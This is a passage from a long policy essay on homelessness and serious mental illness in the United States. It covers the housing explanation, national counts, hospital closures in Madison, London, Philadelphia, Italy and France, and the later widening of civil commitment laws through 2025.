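In *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* (2022), the housing scholar Gregg Colburn and the data scientist Clayton Page Aldern asked why some American cities have so much more homelessness than others, rather than why particular people become homeless. They found that rates of homelessness were high where rents were high and few apartments were vacant. Rates of mental illness, drug use and poverty did not explain the differences between cities, and neither did warm weather. Detroit and Cleveland, for example, are poor and have plenty of mental illness and addiction, but they had far less homelessness than Seattle or San Francisco.

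Other research supports the link with rents. KFF cites a GAO estimate that a $100 increase in median rent is associated with a 9 percent increase in the rate of homelessness. If that compounds, a city where rents are $1,000 higher would have about 2.4 times the rate of homelessness. Some of the gaps between cities are larger than that.

Colburn and Aldern's comparison of cities supports a narrower conclusion than their title, *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem*, suggests. Rates of serious mental illness vary much less from place to place than rates of homelessness do, so they could explain little of the difference between cities. Every state also emptied its hospitals, and if that increased homelessness by the same proportion everywhere, comparing cities would not reveal it. Colburn and Aldern therefore show why Seattle differs from Cleveland, but not whether both cities would have fewer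 homeless people if the country had kept more hospital beds or replaced those it closed with supervised housing.

### Who becomes homeless and how many do

Colburn and Aldern compare the housing market to a game of musical chairs in which one player is on crutches. The crutches explain why that player is left without a chair, but there were too few chairs, so someone would have been left without one anyway.

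In a hypothetical city, 10,000 poor adults compete for the cheapest housing. One thousand of them have a serious mental illness, and each is five times as likely as any of the others to end up without a home. Everyone who finds a home keeps it, and no home stays empty.

| Situation | Cheap places | Homeless people | With serious mental illness | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rents | 9,900 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
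| High rents | 9,500 | 500 | 179 | 321 |
| High rents, but illness is no longer a disadvantage | 9,500 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| High rents, and a hospital houses 200 of the mentally ill people | 9,500 | 300 | 92 | 208 |

The city in the second row has five times as many homeless people as the city in the first, but no more mental illness. Mentally ill people make up 36 percent of the homeless in both, so a survey of either city's shelters would suggest that illness was a major cause. In the third row, treatment has removed the disadvantage, and far fewer mentally ill people are homeless, but other people have taken their place.

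The last row shows what happens if the hospital closes and nothing replaces it. A hospital bed is also a place to live, so the number of homeless people rises from 300 to 500. Of the additional 200, 87 are mentally ill. The other 113 are not, but they lost out on rooms to people who would otherwise have been in the hospital. Steadman and his colleagues suggested something similar, that former patients with benefits had displaced the tenants of cheap hotels. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Closing a hospital without providing housing makes a housing shortage worse, and it does the most harm where there is already a shortage.

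Real housing markets are less rigid. Builders add homes, relatives take people in, and some people are too ill to keep a room even when one is free. Treating or supervising people in that last group can reduce the total number of homeless people as well as change which people are homeless.

### The current counts

HUD's national figures come from a count that local agencies make on one night, usually in the last ten days of January. They count people in shelters and search for those sleeping in places such as cars, parks and abandoned buildings. CC News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026) reports that the January 2025 count found 745,652 people, 266,320 of them unsheltered. The true number was probably higher, because counters miss people outdoors and HUD's definition of homelessness leaves out anyone staying with friends or family.

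The 2025 count of homeless people was 3 percent below the 2024 record, and the number fell again in 2026. *Nationwide Homeless Population Dropped 6.7%* (Schwartz, 2026) reports an analysis by the National Alliance to End Homelessness that found 49,000 fewer homeless people than the year before, the largest annual drop since 2007, which would leave about 697,000. The Alliance gave calmer rental markets and effective services as likely reasons. HUD attributed the 2025 decrease to cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Nobody has suggested that serious mental illness became rarer in those two years.

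In January 2025, 24 percent of homeless adults, or 146,000 people, met HUD's definition of serious mental illness, according to KFF. The definition covers a lasting mental illness or emotional impairment that seriously limits a person's ability to live independently. Local agencies rely mostly on people's own answers or shelter records, and seldom on a psychiatric examination, so they will miss some people who deny being ill and may count some whose distress comes from losing their home.

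Estimates based on diagnostic criteria depend mainly on which disorders they include. *Prevalence of Mental Health Disorders Among Individuals Experiencing Homelessness* (2024) combined 85 studies worldwide and found that 67 percent of homeless adults had a current mental disorder, but that total includes substance use disorders, at 44 percent, and antisocial personality disorder, at 26 percent. Schizophrenia affected 7 percent and bipolar disorder 8 percent. *The prevalence of mental disorders among homeless people in high-income countries* (Gutwinski, Schreiter and colleagues, 2021) put schizophrenia and related disorders at about 12 percent. If the most disabling cases of depression are added, HUD's figure of about a quarter looks reasonable for the conditions that once led to long hospital stays. The claim that two thirds of homeless people are mentally ill is true only under a much broader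 definition of mental illness.

A quarter is still far above the 5 or 6 percent of all adults who have a serious mental illness. With an adult population of about 267 million, these figures suggest that roughly one in a hundred adults with serious mental illness is homeless on a given night, more than five times the rate of about one in 540 among other adults. HUD's definition is probably narrower than the one used for the general population, so the risk for the most disabled people must be higher. *Interventions for the unhoused individual with schizophrenia*, a review of care, cites a study of 102,207 veterans in which 28.2 percent of those with schizophrenia had been homeless, compared with 7.2 percent of similar veterans without it. The review also compares these figures with a rate of 0.2 percent for the general population, but that is about the share of Americans who are homeless on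 a single night, so it shouldn't be compared with the share who were ever homeless during a study.

The recent rise in homelessness is another test of the housing explanation. Homelessness grew by 31 percent between 2019 and 2025, while the share of homeless adults with serious mental illness hardly changed. By KFF's figures, the number of homeless adults rose by about 150,000, and people with a serious mental illness made up only about 30,000 of the increase. If a breakdown in psychiatric care had caused the rise, the share should have gone up, whereas more expensive housing should have left it roughly the same, as in the first two rows of the table.

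However, the number of people HUD classes as chronically homeless, meaning they have a disability and have been homeless for at least a year in total, rose from 106,000 to 170,000 over the same period. This 60 percent increase was about twice the percentage increase in homelessness overall. Many of these disabilities are physical, and the homeless population is aging. But the increase suggests that disabled people are finding it harder to get out of homelessness, even if they make up no larger a share of the people who become homeless.

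Visible street homelessness is a poor guide to how common homelessness is, or how common mental illness is among homeless people. In 2025, 64 percent of homeless people in California were unsheltered, compared with 4 percent in New York, which also has a high rate of homelessness. This is partly because New York City has long had to offer shelter to people who ask for it. Unsheltered people have higher rates of mental illness than those in shelters, so a visitor to Los Angeles will see more homelessness, and more mental illness among homeless people, than a visitor to New York.

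### What homeless Californians reported

*Toward a New Understanding* (2023), from the Benioff Homelessness and Housing Initiative at the University of California, San Francisco, is the largest American survey of homeless people since the mid-1990s. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of about 3,200 homeless adults across California and interviewed 365 of them at length. Participants' median household income was $960 a month in the six months before they became homeless. Most believed that a rent subsidy or a single payment would have kept them housed. Nine in ten had last been housed in California, which is evidence against the idea that the state has so many homeless people because ill people move there for the weather.

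Two thirds of participants also reported current symptoms of mental illness, mostly depression or anxiety, and 12 percent reported hallucinations. About 27 percent had been hospitalized for a mental health condition at some point, and 56 percent of this group had been hospitalized before they first became homeless. So about 15 percent of all participants had been psychiatric inpatients before losing their housing. Their discharge might have been an opportunity to arrange somewhere stable to live. The other 85 percent had either never been in a psychiatric hospital or had entered one only after becoming homeless.

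The California Peace Coalition, an advocacy group, objected in its *Response to UCSF's CASPEH* that the survey underrepresented the most impaired people, noting that the researchers limited the long interviews to people who could discuss a topic at length. That is a fair criticism of the interviews, but the figures above come from the full survey, which had no such requirement. Still, someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to complete any questionnaire, so the figure for hallucinations is probably too low.

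People's own explanations of why they became homeless can also be incomplete. A man who lost his job because of paranoia and then could not pay the rent may truthfully answer that he could not pay the rent. A survey at one point in time also has trouble separating causes from effects, because sleeping outdoors, losing medication and being robbed can all make an illness worse. *Behavioral Health and Homelessness* (2025), a second report on the same survey by the UCSF Benioff Homelessness and Housing Initiative, concluded that mental illness and drug use both contribute to homelessness and get worse because of it. A person who becomes homeless because of high rents may therefore need psychiatric care by the time a room is available.

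## Hospital closures that came with funded care, 1972 to the 2000s

Many former patients in the United States fared badly, but most of them had gone to places that offered little care. If leaving a hospital is itself harmful, patients should also do badly where somebody pays for their housing and treatment. A trial in Wisconsin and two hospital closures, in London and Philadelphia, provide some evidence on whether they do.

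### The Madison trial

In October 1972, the month of the ruling in Lessard's case, the psychiatrist Leonard Stein and his colleague Mary Ann Test began a randomized trial at the Mendota Mental Health Institute in Madison. The court had told Wisconsin to consider available alternatives to the hospital, and Stein and Test were creating one. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Community treatment of the mentally ill*, they took 130 people seeking admission and randomly assigned half to a hospital ward and half to a team that would treat them outside the hospital for fourteen months.

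On average, the patients were 31 and had been in psychiatric hospitals five times. About half had schizophrenia. They were much more like the young people who went in and out of hospitals in the 1970s than the long-stay residents of 1955. The hospital that treated the control group was good and well staffed, and it usually sent patients home within a month. The trial therefore compared intensive help outside the hospital with a short stay and ordinary aftercare, not with life in an asylum.

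*Gold Award* (1974), an account of the program from its second year, describes a staff of 18, all of whom had worked in psychiatric hospitals. They worked from a rented house in downtown Madison in two shifts, from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, with someone on call overnight. They found patients rooms and jobs, went shopping with them, taught them to cook and budget, and kept in touch with their landlords and supervisors. If a patient did not turn up for work, someone went to the patient's home.

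The staff let patients face the consequences of their own behavior. The parents of one woman, Miss J, had brought her to the hospital for what would have been her sixth admission. The team found her a room at the YWCA that night, and she was due to start two days later in a sheltered workshop, a workplace for disabled people. When she walked out after an argument and demanded money for supper, the staff told her she would not get money she had not earned. She later lost her room because of her behavior. After seven months she had an ordinary job, was managing well in another boarding house and needed about two hours of staff time a week.

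The comparison with a control group is more convincing than the article's example, since an article about a prize-winning program will naturally feature a success. By July 1974, 58 of the 65 control patients had been in the hospital, for an average of 26 days. Of the 89 patients the team had taken on by then, some of them very recently, ten had been in the hospital, for an average of 12 days. Averaged over everyone in each group, that is about 23 days per control patient and 1.4 days per team patient.

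This difference was partly built into the treatment, because the team avoided admitting people even though many of them wanted a bed. How the patients lived is a better test of the treatment. Over the first year, the team's patients worked 225 days on average, compared with 89 in the control group. They also had fewer symptoms and were more satisfied with their lives. The police did not arrest them more often, and their families seemed to carry no greater burden. In the first four months, though, the additional work was all in sheltered workshops, and both groups spent about 40 days in ordinary jobs.

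The program cost $800 more per patient over the year than hospital treatment with aftercare, and its patients earned about $1,200 more. Society gained overall, but the agencies that paid the extra cost did not receive those earnings, and health insurance covered few of the services.

After fourteen months the team withdrew. Stein (1980) reported that many of the gains then faded, symptoms returned quickly, and hospital use rose sharply. At least one difference remained at 28 months, when 42 percent of the team's former patients were receiving disability or welfare payments, compared with 63 percent of the control group.

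The relapse is good evidence that the daily help had kept people well without changing them permanently. It also suggests that temporary grants, like those Congress gave the community mental health centers, are a poor way to fund care for such illnesses. The Madison programs later moved to continuous care, according to *A Historical Review of the Madison Model of Community Care*. *Assertive Community Treatment* (Dixon, 2000) describes how the approach spread under that name.

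### Two London hospitals

None of the Madison patients had spent decades in a hospital. In 1985, the psychiatrist Julian Leff set up a team to study what happened to patients who had, as Friern and Claybury hospitals in north London closed. Leff recalls in *The most important things I have learnt in my career* that Friern had 2,500 patients in the 1940s but only about 800 long-stay patients when the study began, so the patients who were easiest to place had probably already left.

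*The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) summarizes the results for 670 patients five years after they left the hospital. All had spent more than a year there, and none had dementia. Nearly 80 percent moved to staffed houses with about eight residents each.

Only four of the 670 are thought to have become homeless, and three of those had been homeless before they entered the hospital. Deaths and suicides did not increase. Dayson made a better comparison for the first year by matching 278 of the early leavers with similar patients who stayed. The two groups died at similar rates, and each had one suicide.

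Thirteen patients committed 15 assaults over the five years. Nine victims were members of the public, and the assaults on them included one attempted murder and three sexual assaults. Three patients went to prison and four to secure units. Some of this violence might have happened on the wards if the hospitals had stayed open, but good housing did not prevent it.

The patients' symptoms were about the same after five years, and although some made friends, most still had very limited social lives. They did have more freedom. The houses had an average of 10 rules, compared with 26 on the wards, and 84 percent of the patients wanted to stay where they were. That preference matters even without medical improvement, because confinement needs a justification and these patients turned out to be able to live outside a hospital.

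Care in the community cost about as much as care in the hospital. Community care averaged £664 a week per patient at 1997–98 prices, but the hospitals discharged the most able patients first, and care for the earliest group cost only £347. A budget based on that group would have covered about half of what was needed. Leff said the good results depended on reinvesting the money and property of the old hospitals in services based on staffed houses.

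### Philadelphia's long-stay patients

Philadelphia State Hospital, which had about 500 patients, closed in 1990. The state gave the city $50 million a year to replace it, whereas in most American closures little of the money had followed the patients. A class action also obliged the authorities to monitor the patients and provide case management. The state paid to start new services before patients left, and places in supervised and supported housing rose from 650 to 1,733. Housing had been a serious gap in the federal program. Friedman points out in *Mental Health Policy in the United States* that the five services community mental health centers had to provide did not include it.

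In *Service Utilization and Cost of Community Care for Discharged State Hospital Patients*, Rothbard, Kuno and colleagues (1999) followed 321 discharged patients who had spent an average of nearly ten years in the hospital. During the three years of follow-up, about 2 percent entered a homeless shelter and 2 percent were arrested. Roughly half spent no time in a psychiatric hospital during the three years, while 11 percent were in one continuously or returned every year. Twenty-four people died, none of them by suicide.

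These results are partly due to selection, because the study left out the geriatric and forensic wards and included only people judged able to live outside. Within that group, the findings are close to London's. Philadelphia also reported a large saving, with community care costing about $60,000 a year per person compared with an estimated $130,000 in the hospital. The true saving is uncertain because the hospital figure is an average that includes the wards the study left out, and the community figure omits disability income, which was worth about $8,700 a year to each recipient.

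Rothbard, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Service Use and Cost in 2002 Among Clients in Community Settings*, looked at 150 of the former long-stay patients more than a decade after they left. By 2005, 9 percent had entered a shelter at some point and 3 percent had been in a county jail. The sample included only survivors who had stayed on Medicaid throughout 2002, so it probably missed some of the people who had done worst. Philadelphia, unlike the Madison team, had not withdrawn its help. Almost all of the 150 still had a case manager, who spent more than an hour a week on each person, and two thirds lived in state-funded housing.

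Of the 590 people in the original discharge group, 37 percent had died by 2002, at an average age of 63. People with schizophrenia die early wherever they live, and nobody followed a similar group who stayed in a hospital, so the figure does not show whether the move shortened or lengthened their lives.

Other closures also went fairly well. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services* (Dalton-Locke and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies from seven countries and found that most patients remained stable after leaving. But only one study assigned patients at random, and the studies were generally of low quality.

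### The patients who came afterward

Homelessness was more common among Philadelphia's newer patients. *Homelessness Among Persons With Serious Mental Illness* (2000) examined 438 people whom general hospitals had referred for longer psychiatric care between 1990 and 1992. Of these, 24 percent entered a public shelter between 1990 and 1993, compared with 2 percent of the former long-stay patients over a similar period. About half of those who became homeless did so for the first time after the referral. Where the length of shelter stays was known, the median was four days over the following year.

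The two groups lived in the same city and were covered by the same unusually generous budget, but the long-stay patients had a team responsible for them and usually a place in a staffed home from the day they left the hospital. Many of the newer patients had only outpatient treatment, and those who became homeless had received about as much of it as those who did not. About a third of the homeless group received intensive case management, but only after they had been in a shelter.

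This suggests that secure housing and personal support protected people better than treatment alone. The comparison is imperfect because the newer patients who became homeless were also poorer and more likely to use drugs than the others in their group. The shelter records began only in 1989, so they cannot show whether the closure made homelessness more common. But the study fits the argument that the people most at risk were those who fell ill after long stays had ended, and a closure plan that covers only the hospital's current residents leaves them out.

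### Beds that were still needed

In London, 38 percent of the former long-stay patients returned to a hospital at least once in five years, and 10 percent were in one when the five years ended. Leff and colleagues concluded that planners should keep nine or ten beds for every 100 long-stay patients who leave, or more than 60 for the 670 in the study. Instead, the plan for replacing Friern reduced the number of admission beds in general hospitals. The wards were soon in crisis, duty psychiatrists were more often unable to find beds for patients who needed admission, and the authorities had to reverse the cut.

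The closure also left 72 patients, about half of them recently aggressive, whom the staff considered too disturbed for ordinary homes. They moved to four special units, some with 1.7 staff members for every patient, at an average cost of £1,158 a week. After a year they had hardly changed, but after five years their problem behavior had fallen by more than half, and 40 percent had moved to ordinary community homes. The rest still needed more than a staffed house could offer. Someone judging the units after one year would have concluded that these patients needed permanent confinement, which was wrong for many of them.

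Philadelphia, facing a similar need, opened 60 hospital beds for longer treatment and 100 places in closely supervised residences. After the closure, the yearly cost of psychiatric care rose from about $49,000 to $67,000 per patient for people who would once have had shorter stays in the state hospital. Closing a hospital could therefore make newer patients more expensive to treat even while it saved money on former residents.

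### Italy stops admissions

Italy applied the policy nationwide. Law 180, passed in May 1978, stopped new admissions to public mental hospitals immediately and readmissions two years later. Patients who needed a bed were to go to psychiatric wards of no more than 15 beds in general hospitals, and new local services were to treat everyone else.

The law did not require proof of danger for compulsory treatment. It allowed forced admission, with the mayor's authorization, if a patient urgently needed treatment, refused it, and could not be treated outside the hospital. Italy closed its mental hospitals while keeping a rule much closer to a need-for-treatment standard than to *Lessard*.

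Italy stopped new admissions and let the existing hospital population decline over two decades, whereas American hospitals kept admitting people while they discharged others faster. Barbui, Papola and Saraceno (2018), in *Forty years without mental hospitals in Italy*, report that the number of patients fell from 78,538 in 1978 to 7,704 in 1998, and that the last hospitals had closed by 2000.

Compulsory admissions in Italy fell from more than 20,000 in 1978 to fewer than 9,000 in 2015. The suicide rate rose from 7.1 per 100,000 people in 1978 to 8.8 in 1985, but had fallen to 6.3 by 2012. Forensic hospitals held fewer people in 2012 than in 1980. These national trends are reassuring, but they cannot isolate the effect of the law. Some people who would once have been patients may also have gone to ordinary prisons, and Italy has no national figures on mental illness there.

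The results varied greatly between regions. In 2015, 87 percent of patients in Trento had an outpatient visit within thirty days of leaving a psychiatric ward, compared with 30 percent in Umbria. Compulsory admissions were about 26 times as common in Marche as in Bolzano. *A follow-up on patients with severe mental disorders in Sardinia* reports that the island was slow to build local services, and that ten years after the law its severely ill patients were going in and out of general hospitals more often. According to *Mental healthcare in South Tyrol*, some regions created exemplary services while others did not. Every region had the same law, so these differences must come from how the regions carried it out and from their circumstances, including money.

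Preparing residents to leave also helped. *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital* (Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues, 2005) compared residents in Como who had six months of intensive rehabilitation before leaving with others who had routine care. Those who had the intensive rehabilitation were less disabled throughout the next five years.

Italy did not do away with long-term beds. The table uses the international figures that Barbui and colleagues collected, mostly for about 2014.

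| Per 100,000 people | Italy | France | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 8 | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| Beds in mental hospitals | 0 | 72 | 8 | 19 |
| Psychiatric beds in general hospitals | 11 | 23 | 51 | 14 |
| Beds in community residences | 46 | not available | 2 | 22 |

Counting all three kinds of bed, Italy has about 57 per 100,000 people and the United States about 56. Most of Italy's beds are in community residences, where the average stay is more than two years, and more than six in Veneto. An earlier survey found that almost half of the residents did not take part even in daily chores. Barbui and colleagues warn that these residences could revert to custodial care.

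### Why France kept its services

France had far more psychiatrists and hospital beds than Italy or the United States, though in the early 1960s it had seemed less committed to public care than the United States. Perera (2025), in *Deinstitutionalization in France*, attributes the later growth of French public care to an alliance between public psychiatric workers and their managers, which American psychiatry lacked.

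In 1960 France's health ministry suggested dividing the country into sectors of about 67,000 people, each with its own psychiatric team. The plan was not binding, but a 1955 decree had already raised the central government's share of the running costs of local mental health clinics from 20 to 80 percent. The American centers lacked this kind of support. Yet *Deinstitutionalization in France* shows that the money went largely unused for more than a decade, and by 1975 only 371 of 737 planned sectors had signed agreements. Perera argues that few people worked outside the hospitals, so few had a reason to demand the funds.

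This began to change in May 1968. French public psychiatrists had their own union, separate from doctors in private practice, and they joined that month's protests with an administrative strike. The government agreed to expand the supply of public mental health workers and gave the psychiatrists more influence over services. As the workforce grew, it demanded more money, which helped it grow further. In the United States, this cycle had run in reverse.

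The unused decree is strong evidence that funding does not create services unless an organized group claims it. Perera's account is less informative about patients, because it explains how much care a country supplies rather than how well people live. Workers who defend their jobs may also defend hospital beds that patients would be happier without.

French services have also come under strain. Elitsha's *France's mental health professionals are on the verge of a breakdown* (2018) reported that 2,525 mental health posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff. A nurse at a hospital in Rouen said that a shortage of beds had put teenagers on adult wards and led to sexual assaults. Eight people there went on hunger strike for 18 days and won a promise of more staff, though fewer than they had asked for.

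## The return to wider commitment, 1979 to 2026

Washington State narrowed its commitment law in 1973 and widened it again in 1979, while state hospitals across the country were still emptying. Durham and Carr explain in *Use of Summons in Involuntary Civil Commitment* that the 1973 law ended indefinite commitment. It allowed holds of 72 hours, then 14 days, then 90 days, followed by renewable 180-day terms. To be committed, a patient had to be likely to do serious harm, or be in danger of serious physical harm because he could not meet his own essential needs. Families and mental health workers complained that they often could not get ill people committed.

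Then a murder case drew wide publicity. *The impact of public policy and publicity on admissions* (Pierce, Durham and Fisher, 1986) reports that a state hospital had refused to admit the defendant as a voluntary patient before the killing. The case very probably helped to bring about the new law, but a law on involuntary commitment was an odd remedy, because the hospital had not needed more power to confine him in order to admit him.

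The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Illness-Commitment, Treatment Procedure* (1979) added a second kind of grave disability. It covered people whose routine functioning had severely deteriorated, as shown by "repeated and escalating loss of cognitive or volitional control", and who were not getting care essential to their health or safety. The state no longer had to show that physical harm was close. The law also made substantial damage to other people's property a ground for commitment.

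### Voluntary patients lose their beds

In the county where the murder took place, involuntary admissions rose a year before the law changed. *A Ten-Year Study of Civil Commitments in Washington State*, which followed a mid-sized county from 1974, also found that detentions began to rise a year before the change. Officials could evidently commit more people under the old wording once they wanted to. Appelbaum later found that courts similarly bent strict laws.

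The new law still led to more commitments throughout the state, and *The impact of broadened civil commitment standards on admissions* describes the short-term rise as abrupt. Durham (1985), in *Implications of Need-for-Treatment Laws*, found that commitments relied more on grave disability than before, even for patients who had been violent. Grave disability was probably easier to prove than a prediction of violence.

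But the hospitals did not grow to match. One of the two state hospitals limited its admissions, and the other phased out voluntary patients about as fast as committed ones arrived. *Legal intervention in civil commitment* (Durham and Pierce, 1986) describes a "virtual disappearance" of voluntary patients from the state hospitals. Pierce and colleagues found that people who had once entered voluntarily became more likely to enter involuntarily, so part of the increase in commitments came from former voluntary patients returning under court order.

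After 1979, a man like the one in the murder case would have been easier to commit but less likely to get a bed if he asked for one. This gives people who know they are getting ill a bad incentive, because they may have to get worse before a hospital will take them.

By 1981 Western State Hospital was full and turning patients away. The Washington Supreme Court later wrote, in an opinion published by FindLaw, that the commitment system had been "regularly overwhelmed" since 1979. The court relied on a 1985 study by Durham and the law professor John La Fond.

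Many of the detentions were repeats. In the ten-year study, 21 percent of patients accounted for 45 percent of detentions, or about three each. The number of 72-hour detentions rose more sharply than the number of longer commitments. The wider law led to more people being detained, but the long stays of the 1950s did not return.

The courts accepted the new definition. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the state's power to confine people who cannot care for themselves in *In re Detention of Thomas Labelle* (1986), but held that the state could not confine people just because treatment would help them.

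### A safeguard on the gentler procedure

Washington also had a milder way to begin a commitment. A county mental health worker could send a summons that gave someone at least 24 hours to report for a 72-hour evaluation. Mary Ann Harris received one shortly before midnight on the Friday before a Memorial Day weekend. Her 67-year-old mother said she had needed medical attention after a fight with Harris. Harris found a lawyer instead of reporting to the hospital. In 1982 the state's highest court ruled that a judge must find the person probably dangerous before anyone could issue a summons.

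This may have helped patients less than it seems, because emergency detention still required no judge, and the same county workers decided which procedure to use. Durham and Carr predicted that these workers would almost entirely stop sending summonses and detain people as emergencies instead. Local staff told Durham and Carr that this was already happening. If so, about 200 people a year in the two largest counties would lose the chance to go home and pack a bag, and get no earlier hearing in return.

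### Wisconsin's fifth standard

Wisconsin took longer to widen its law. In 1982 Governor Lee Dreyfus appointed a committee, with Treffert among its members, to find a way to treat seriously ill people who faced harm but did not qualify for commitment. Psychiatric News' *Wisconsin Court Rejects Attempt To Narrow Commitment Law* (2002) reports that the committee's first bill reached the legislature in 1984 and that a version passed only in 1996. Civil libertarians and some patients opposed it. Some community psychiatrists also opposed it because they took it as a criticism of their work or feared that it would take money from their programs.

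The law became known as the fifth standard because it added a fifth way to show that someone was dangerous. The state has to prove all of these points:

- The person has a history of major mental illness and needs treatment to prevent further disability or deterioration.
- Someone has explained the advantages and disadvantages of treatment and the alternatives to it, and because of the illness the person cannot express an understanding of them or is substantially unable to apply it to his own case.
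- Without treatment, the person will suffer severe mental, emotional or physical harm that leads to a loss of independent functioning or of control over thoughts or actions.

As quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), the statute left out people alleged to be drug dependent or developmentally disabled.

Sprecher had required immediate danger even when a patient could not decide about treatment. The fifth standard makes that inability part of the danger. It answers some of the doubts Livermore and his co-authors raised in 1968, because a doctor has to test the patient's understanding and cannot simply treat a refusal as a symptom. It would also have let a court help the woman who starved to death in Treffert's account, if her illness had kept her from understanding what she was refusing.

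The test case concerned Dennis H., a man with a similar problem. He had schizophrenia and refused to eat or drink, which had once put him in the hospital with kidney failure. In July 2000 his father, his case manager and his psychiatrist asked for his commitment, and a Milwaukee court ordered six months. His lawyers argued that the standard was vague and that the Constitution required an immediate danger. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *In re the Commitment of Dennis H* (2002). The court reasoned that people who cannot make an informed decision about treatment are more vulnerable to severe deterioration than people who can. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Mental Health Commitment*, the court stressed that mental illness alone does not meet the standard.

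The facts of Dennis H.'s case favored the state. He had already had kidney failure from not drinking, so almost anyone would agree that he was in physical danger. The standard also covers people whose expected harm is purely mental, and his case did not show how well courts would handle such cases.

The law professor Kenneth Kress made the strongest legal argument for going that far. In *Brief of Kenneth J. Kress, Amicus Curiae*, he argued that the U.S. Supreme Court had never required danger when a state commits someone for his own care. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, the Court had said that a state may not confine "without more" a harmless person who can live safely outside. Kress argued that "treatment" makes sense in place of "more", while "dangerousness" does not, because the sentence already says the person is harmless. On his reading, the Court had left room for a state to confine a harmless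 person in order to treat him.

Four justices wrote in a 1992 case that commitment requires both illness and danger. Kress answered that the question had not been before them and that the fifth justice had limited her vote to Louisiana's rules for people acquitted as insane. He was right that the Court had left the question open, but it had not decided it in his favor. The third of his own three conditions for commitment was that the state actually provide treatment. By that test, a state that commits more people than it can treat loses its justification, which is close to what Birnbaum had argued in 1960.

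Wisconsin has meanwhile remained strict about procedure. Sherman and Landess (2025), in *Procedural Protections in Civil Commitment Proceedings*, describe the case of M.A.C., a homeless woman whose commitment and medication orders Waukesha County wanted to extend in 2022. She never received notice of her hearing. Neither of the two doctors appointed to examine her managed to speak to her, yet both reported that she could not make an informed choice about medication. The county called no witnesses, and the judge extended both orders for a year by default.

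In 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that the county had to notify the patient herself as well as her lawyer, that a court may not decide such a case by default, and that the doctors' reports were not enough evidence for forced medication. Lessard had faced a similar problem, with less than a day's notice of her own hearing. Although the ruling was meant to protect patients, it could also lead to their detention. If a homeless patient doesn't appear, the court can postpone the hearing while the commitment lasts, or it can have the patient detained and hold the hearing within seven days, which could mean up to a week in a locked ward.

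### Olmstead and the right to leave

While states were making commitment easier, the U.S. Supreme Court limited their ability to keep some patients in hospitals. *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) concerned Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, two women with mental illness and intellectual disabilities. They had entered a Georgia state hospital voluntarily and remained there after the staff treating them concluded that they could live outside it. The Court held that isolating people in an institution without justification is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

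A state must therefore offer a place in the community if its own professionals think it suitable, the patient does not object, and the state can reasonably provide it, given its resources and the needs of other patients. It can meet this duty with a working plan and a waiting list that moves at a reasonable pace. *Olmstead* can thus oblige a state to create some alternatives, within limits, whereas under *Lessard* courts were to consider only those that already existed.

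The decision applies once the professionals agree that a person no longer needs a hospital, so it does not stop a state from committing someone who does. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, worried that states afraid of lawsuits would push people out of proper care into places with too little supervision. Kennedy also wrote that the worst confinement for an untreated patient can be "the imprisonment inflicted by his own mind", a passage Kress quoted at the end of his brief.

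### California, New York and the federal order

California had been among the first states to restrict commitment, but in 2023 it widened its definition of grave disability with Senate Bill 43. The definition had covered people who could not provide for their own food, clothing or shelter, and the law added personal safety and necessary medical care. A man who refuses treatment for an infected leg because of a delusion might now qualify even if he has a room and eats regularly. A severe substance use disorder can also be the sole cause of the disability, although Wisconsin had excluded drug dependence from its fifth standard. The law also made it easier for experts in conservatorship hearings to rely on other clinicians' notes in the medical record. Counties could wait until January 2026 to apply the new definition, and most did.

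New York's first major step also followed a killing by a man who had sought help. *Denial of Access to Individuals Seeking Inpatient Care* recounts that Andrew Goldstein walked into Creedmoor, the state hospital that had held Edward Stephens for three decades, and asked to stay. The hospital was cutting costs and let him go. He later pushed Kendra Webdale in front of a subway train. According to *Cross-Cultural Notions of Risk and Liberty*, Kendra's Law let judges, from 1999, order some patients to accept treatment outside the hospital, and let the authorities bring patients in for evaluation if they did not comply.

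In May 2025 New York changed its test for hospital commitment as part of the state budget. A person can now qualify as a danger to himself if mental illness leaves him unable or unwilling to provide for essential needs such as food, shelter or medical care. State officials had told hospitals in 2022 that they could read the old law this way, so the change may have mattered most to doctors who had been reluctant to do so. Commitment also used to require certificates from two physicians, and a psychiatric nurse practitioner can now supply one of them.

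The federal government joined in on July 24, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*. The order proposed to move homeless people into long-term institutions through civil commitment. It directed the attorney general to seek to overturn court rulings and end court-supervised settlements that stood in the way. It also directed federal agencies to help states adopt "maximally flexible" commitment standards and, when awarding certain grants, to favor states with wider standards and bans on street camping.

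A president cannot rewrite state commitment laws, and overturning *Lessard* would have changed little, because in the 1970s Wisconsin had replaced the law the case concerned. *O'Connor* and *Addington* still bind every state, and only the Supreme Court can overturn them. The order's practical effect came mainly through the grants. It also called for an end to federal support for "housing first", the policy of giving homeless people permanent homes without first requiring treatment or sobriety. In a November 2025 notice, HUD tried to limit permanent housing to 30 percent of its main homelessness grants. The limit would have cut the kind of support that had kept most of Philadelphia's former patients out of shelters. States sued, and HUD withdrew the notice in December.

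The order also could not remove the IMD exclusion, which Congress had written into the Medicaid statute. Earlier administrations had loosened the exclusion. Since 2016, Medicaid managed care plans have been able to cover up to 15 days a month in a psychiatric institution, and since 2018 states have been able to apply for waivers that cover stays averaging no more than 30 days. These exceptions cover crisis care, but a state that wanted the long-term institutions the order described would still have to pay most of the bill for working-age adults, as it had in 1965.

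### Borderline cases in Pittsburgh

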